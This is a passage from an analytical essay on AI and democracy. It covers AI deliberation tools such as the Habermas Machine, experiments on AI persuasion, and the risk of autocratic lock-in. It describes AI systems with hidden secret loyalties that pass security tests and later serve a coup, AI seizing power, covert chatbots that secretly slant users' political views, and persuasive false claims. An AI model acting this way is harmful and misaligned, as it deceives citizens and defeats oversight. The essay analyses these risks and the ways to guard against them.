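The 2026 paper has eleven authors. Collins is not one of them, but six had worked on the Habermas Machine. The eleven assess the machine against a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that it is hard to have political equality, mass participation and real deliberation all at once. An election counts everyone equally and includes millions, but requires no deliberation. An online forum lets anyone join a discussion, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly can give its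 members an equal hearing and time to think, but most of the public does not take part.

Their case is best supported on equality, because the 2024 study measured how much weight minority opinions received. But the simulated election is fair only if the model predicts everyone's rankings about equally well, and language models may do worse with people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. Training matters as well as size, since the original model, though small and dated, performed better than an off-the-shelf version of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

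They have a proposal for broader participation but no results, because the groups they studied had at most five members. Language models can now read thousands of opinions at once, but a statement meant to please thousands of people may be too bland to be useful, and it would be hard to check whether the model had invented some of the opinions behind it. They propose dividing a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The model would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

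However, layers can distort a result. If each stage followed its majority, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine looks for compromise and gives dissenters extra weight, which should reduce the distortion, but only a trial could show by how much. A national exercise would need several more layers.

The evidence on the quality of deliberation is mixed. Participants in the 2024 study often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and users of an automated moderator on a Stanford platform rated their discussions about as highly as people with human moderators did. Proposals for AI systems that supply expert information or coach people to express their views are mostly still ideas.

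The time people are willing to spend also limits scale. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that a mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This proposal is open to Lazar and Manuali's objection about civic virtue.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted people to steer discussion towards consensus, so a machine that optimizes for agreement may work against the kind of deliberation Habermas had in mind. Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply in effect that common ground can include a clear account of where people disagree. This answers part of the objection, but the machine's training still rewards statements that people endorse, and people may prefer a vague statement that hides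 a disagreement to one that describes it clearly.

### When the result matters

No law or budget depended on what the 2024 participants endorsed. Five people can easily agree that the retirement age should reflect people's ability to work, but a law has to name an age and say who is exempt. Those who would lose money under the law might then withdraw their approval. Tessler, Evans and colleagues see the machine's statements as proposals for people to revise, approve or reject, not as binding policy. They leave open whether participants would still act in good faith if the political stakes were real.

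The system also relies on people being sincere. In a binding process, a trade association could coach its members on what to write. Revised statements give extra weight to dissenters, so participants might gain by posing as dissenters, for instance by writing an aggrieved criticism of a draft they privately like. The system's complexity makes such tactics hard to predict, but people who used it repeatedly might learn what works. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call for researchers to attack the system deliberately and look for ways to detect or discourage insincere answers.

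### The same technology as a persuader

An AI mediator tries to write what the group already partly believes, but the same kind of language model can also argue for whatever its operator wants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, UK participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

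| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, did paid research and could win up to £1,000. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its usual replies were 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

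In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims AI can fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. These findings blur that distinction, because citizens who cannot tell false reasons from true ones are poorly placed to reject the false ones.

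Most of AI's persuasive effect fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation could therefore matter a lot the night before an election, though it may matter little if it happens long before.

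These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would argue with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

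Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. That is good evidence about general-purpose chatbots, but it is less reassuring about Collins's AI adviser, which people would use specifically to talk about politics, perhaps shortly before voting. An adviser with a hidden slant would combine the secrecy of the covert chatbot with the kind of long, focused conversation that had ten times the covert chatbot's effect.

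## Whether AI would concentrate political power or spread it

When Wiblin asked Collins which bad outcomes from AI, other than extinction, he thought about most, Collins named autocratic lock-in. He put no probability on it and did not insist it was the worst outcome short of extinction. He feared that countries would let their institutions drift as the technology improved, and discover too late that they had strengthened autocracies relative to democracies.

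### How autocratic rule could become hard to reverse

Better prediction, monitoring and control could improve public services, but they would also help a dictator. In the interview with Collins that Wiblin and Harris published, Wiblin gave the example of software that reads every message people send and listens through the microphones in almost every room. No force of human informers could cover so much. Collins said that China had spent more on internal security than on defence for several years, though he thought Western reports about its "social credit" system were mostly wrong.

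Surveillance also influences people who aren't being watched. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on Michel Foucault's account of the panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is looking, to explain why expecting punishment is enough to make people obey. If enough would-be protesters stay quiet, each sees less opposition than exists, and a movement may never form.

Collins's ideas for serving citizens could also help autocrats. He notes in the third Mars essay that many autocracies worry deeply about public dissatisfaction. If a system invited people to describe their grievances at length, a dictator could use it to learn which complaints to fix and which towns to police. He could then address some complaints, such as the price of bread, while continuing to arrest his critics.

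### Whether it could happen in the United States or Britain

Collins said in 2023 that he was "certainly not worried in the medium term" about countries like these becoming autocratic. He did not say how long the medium term was or why he was confident. He was concerned that they would miss chances to improve government.

Some later writers take the danger inside democracies more seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could make non-democratic regimes more stable and turn liberal democracies authoritarian. One reason is that even dictators currently depend on other people. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep paying them, and any of these people may refuse. AI systems that obeyed the president could do these jobs instead.

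Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, developed this idea with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in the report *AI-Enabled Coups*. The report is the subject of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) and describes three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that pass an army's security tests and later turn on the government. Or a few insiders could have sole use of AI that far surpasses everyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and gather power until nobody could stop them.

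In the 2023 interview, Wiblin had compared an AI system that seizes power for itself to an army that stages a coup against its government, and Collins accepted the comparison. In Davidson's scenarios, the AI does what its human master wants. Research that makes AI more obedient would therefore help prevent the takeover Wiblin had in mind, but on its own it could make the kind in Davidson's scenarios easier.

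Collins and Davidson may differ mainly over how long rulers will need other people. Collins objected to the common picture of China as a single actor. Chinese companies compete fiercely and often want things the Communist Party does not, and he said every government has trouble getting people to do what its leaders intend. That difficulty limits what an autocrat can do, and Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to remove much of it. Collins's confidence about the United States and Britain is easier to share if the difficulty lasts through his medium term.

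Plotters would probably not stop needing other people's cooperation all at once. An army would take years to replace its soldiers, and for some time plotters would still need people to run power stations and repair machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power should explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson's first route provides part of that explanation, because soldiers who might refuse an order are a means of correction, and the plotter has removed them. It is less clear why courts and legislators would have let one person command an automated army. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to prevent this early, for instance by buying critical AI systems from several independent suppliers and auditing them for secret loyalties.

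A democracy can also decay without a coup. *From Democracies to Autocracies* explains that some scholars describe rulers who undermine courts, media and elections, while others describe rulers who keep these institutions and use them to consolidate power. Summerfield and colleagues report that American activists use an AI tool called EagleAI to challenge voter registrations in bulk, sometimes on weak evidence, and that at least one county in Georgia has approved it for maintaining its electoral roll. A group could file so many challenges just before a deadline that officials could not review them. Although this is well short of autocracy, it is worse than missing a chance to improve government.

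### Asking the public about AI

Wiblin said that only about 10,000 scientists are building AI, and that many of them believe they are about to transform the world. He said nobody had really asked voters in the scientists' own countries about this, let alone a subsistence farmer in Mozambique. Collins agreed completely and added that the group is unrepresentative and does not know what most people want. He sees this as a more extreme form of an old problem, since people already depend on many technologies they neither chose nor understand.

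Collins said he would worry about AI policy made without substantial public consultation even if the most competent technocrats were in charge. He praised the alignment assemblies run by the Collective Intelligence Project, which ask large and ideally representative groups what worries them most about AI. The assemblies used an online platform but otherwise worked much like traditional citizens' assemblies. He hopes AI will eventually make such discussions deeper and larger, but he does not want governments to wait for it. He pointed to Taiwan, which consulted the public on how to regulate ride-sharing services such as Uber.

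Collins thinks most people can judge possible futures quite well if someone describes them clearly, but have more trouble working out which policies lead to which future. If he is right, an assembly would be better at saying how much delay people would accept for greater safety than at writing a technical standard for testing models. Wiblin preferred a citizens' jury of 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen people, paid to study AI for months or years. He expected that even they would find that the experts disagreed and would have to decide anyway.

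A weakness of such exercises is that a company or government can ignore the result. Henry Farrell, writing on Programmable Mutter, cites OpenAI's call for ways to gather "democratic" input on how its AI should behave. The company asked, for example, how a chatbot should present disputed views, and said the first experiments would not bind it. Farrell points out that the call left out the questions closest to OpenAI's business, including who decides when to release a new model and who gets the money.

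Collins suggested that a citizens' assembly could decide how to divide public research money between present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, and the risk of human extinction. People disagree about the right division, but they might still accept one that an assembly had chosen by a fair procedure. A legislature could promise in advance to fund whatever split the assembly recommended, which would give the participants actual power over a budget.

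### Fewer developers or more openness

Public consultation would also have to deal with a conflict that Collins doesn't think anyone can eliminate. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction tend to want a few developers working closely with government, while people who fear this less tend to want open research and access for small firms, which Collins says have historically gone together with open societies. He had worked in both an open culture and a secretive one. Researchers at DeepMind won prestige by publishing, while people in government could tell fewer people about their work the more impressive it was.

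Wiblin thought the choice depended largely on the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, it makes sense to put openness first, but if it is 1 in 2, worries about competition law look trivial. Collins compared this to the American argument over guns. Few people would let their neighbours own hydrogen bombs, and few would ban kitchen knives, so the dispute is over where to draw a line between them. Researchers have plenty of data on gun deaths, but none on extinction by AI. Collins also warned that many people in the past believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and that the world would probably be worse if societies had set aside their other values each time.

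Davidson's work makes the choice between consolidation and openness harder, because it gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to distrust consolidation too. Insiders could most easily keep the best AI for themselves if it were built by a handful of developers with close ties to the state. But openness is hard to undo. Collins mentioned running a speech-recognition model on his own laptop, and once thousands of people have copied a model, no regulator can recall every copy.

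*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither pattern is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether anyone can hold the people in charge to account and contest their decisions. One compromise would be to have a few well-guarded developers but give courts, legislators and rival agencies enough access to see what those developers are doing. Better protection against hackers would help under almost any arrangement. Collins agreed that hackers could steal a powerful model from the country that built it, which would make winning a race to build one much less useful.

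### Who builds the system and who checks it

The same problem of control arises with any AI said to represent voters. When Collins described such a system, Wiblin asked who would make it, and Collins added, "And who validates it, right?" He noted that people already doubt much simpler methods. Some Americans who rejected the 2020 election result claimed that voting machines had miscounted, and even a hand count depends on the people in the room.

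Collins pointed out that people trust planes without understanding them. But if a summary of what 50 million people want were wrong, there would be no sign of it as obvious as a crash.

Inspectors could still check parts of the system. They could confirm that the software in use was the version they had approved, test it on invented citizens with known wishes, and repeat the final calculation if its rule was public. Citizens could also read what the system had recorded about them. Suppose someone had falsified 1% of these records. If auditors asked 300 randomly chosen citizens to check their own, the chance that at least one of those records was false would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one person in ten noticed an error in their own record, the auditors would need to ask about 3,000 people for the same chance of catching one.

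An audit of this kind would not expose a system that had steered the conversation. If the system had talked a voter out of supporting a wealth tax, she would read that she opposed the tax and sincerely confirm it. Tests with invented citizens might reveal a consistent slant, but a system with a secret loyalty could pass those tests and favour the people it served only in a close election.

A single system would also be an attractive target for tampering. A corrupt official at one polling station can tamper with one pile of ballots, but someone who altered a model that talked to every voter could affect the whole electorate. Collins calls centralised points of failure "always a bad design choice" and says people still poorly understand how to test and debug machine learning. He also warns that a system could give members of marginalised groups worse suggestions in ways they couldn't detect.

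Competition among AI advisers would help keep power from concentrating. A voter could consult one from her union and another from a newspaper, and ask why their advice differed, although both might share a bias if they ran on the same model. Competition would help less with AI representatives that wrote law together, because the country would still need a single set of laws, and somebody would have to run the system that produced it.

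### What privacy technology can protect

A political AI would collect far more information about a voter than a ballot does. A long conversation could reveal her reasons, her religion, her health and her opinion of the president, while a secret ballot keeps even her choice private. Collins asks how anyone could guarantee that the data would be used only for its intended purpose. He thinks four technologies could reduce the risk, though he considered them unready for widespread use when he wrote the essay.

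Federated learning trains a model on each person's own device and sends back changes to the model instead of the raw conversations. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data it cannot read. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations work out a result together while each keeps its own data hidden.

For example, a voter who supports a bill could record her vote as 1 and split it into three random-looking numbers that add up to 1, such as 57, −20 and −36. An opponent's vote of 0 could become 12, 31 and −43. Each voter sends one number to each of three rival organisations, which add up what they receive and get 69, 11 and −79. Those totals add up to 1, the correct number of supporters, although no organisation has seen how anyone voted. But if all three pooled their data, they could work out every vote.

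Differential privacy adds random noise, so that a published result reveals very little about any one person. In a simple version, everyone answers the question "Do you oppose the government?" after flipping a coin. Anyone who gets heads tells the truth. Anyone who gets tails flips again, then says yes for heads and no for tails. If 60% of people oppose the government, about 55% will say yes, made up of 30% telling the truth and 25% following the coin. An analyst who knows the procedure can work backwards to 60%, but no individual's "yes" proves disloyalty.

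Collins also sees a use for these tools in governing AI itself. In the interview, he gave the example of regulators who want to know what a model can do, or how large a training run was, without collecting intrusive data. His GovAI profile lists a paper on the subject, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*.

None of the four techniques controls what the people in charge do with an accurate result. A government that learned that 60% of one city opposed it could cut the city's budget or send in more police without knowing any opponent's name. Encryption also cannot stop an AI adviser from misleading the voter it is talking to. Collins adds that privacy tools might change how much surveillance people will tolerate. If citizens accepted microphones in public places because they were told the software would report only crimes, a later government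 could change the definition of a crime.

### Democracy as a contest for power

Farrell sees democracy as a struggle over power, so he and the political scientist Hahrie Han doubt that randomly chosen assemblies can do much of what democracy requires. Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who compared one kind of representation to a map. A randomly selected assembly may resemble the public as closely as a good map resembles a country, but this only provides information about the public. The public has not authorised the members to act for it, and the assembly has usually disbanded before anyone can hold them to account. Farrell suspects that engineers like such assemblies because they resemble the familiar technical problem of making a small but usable copy of something large. Collins's description of the ballot as lossy compression fits that suspicion.

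Farrell and Han put more weight on lasting groups. People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result if they expect to compete again, and members of such groups learn to bargain with allies they disagree with. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers and childcare providers. When the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. The coalition negotiated, stayed together, and the next year helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. An AI mediator could not have supplied the trust these groups had built in years of regular meetings, though it might have summarised their disagreement over abortion in seconds.

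This is a serious problem for the idea that better information about preferences would by itself give the public more control. It is less of a problem for the tools themselves, because a coalition like ISAIAH could use an AI mediator to settle its own demands, a use Farrell and Han allow for. Organised groups are also not always good for democracy. Some civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise, and people with little money or free time often have no strong group to speak for them. A randomly chosen assembly can at least include such people.

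The criticism applies only partly to the 2024 review by Summerfield and colleagues, which Collins co-wrote. The review acknowledges theories that treat democracy as a struggle among leaders for votes or among interest groups for influence. It warns that AI could help leaders centralise the state, could concentrate wealth in a few companies, and could let politicians blame a machine when a policy fails, much as one airline tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's bad advice. But most of the benefits it describes come from better information, better public services and wider deliberation, and few involve parties, unions or social movements.

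Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version, *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and Collins was again one of the 23 authors. Because it has so many authors, the paper does not show whether Collins himself has become more worried about the United States since 2023.

Lasting groups would also be vulnerable if rulers stopped needing people. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that industrialisation brought workers together in important industries where they could strike, and that modern states came to depend on ordinary people for taxes and military service. Scholars disagree about which of these changes produced democracy, but together they gave citizens many ways to put pressure on rulers who refused their demands. If AI did the work instead, citizens would have less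 of this power. A rail union whose members no longer drove the trains could still meet and agree on a demand, but it could not stop the trains if the government said no.
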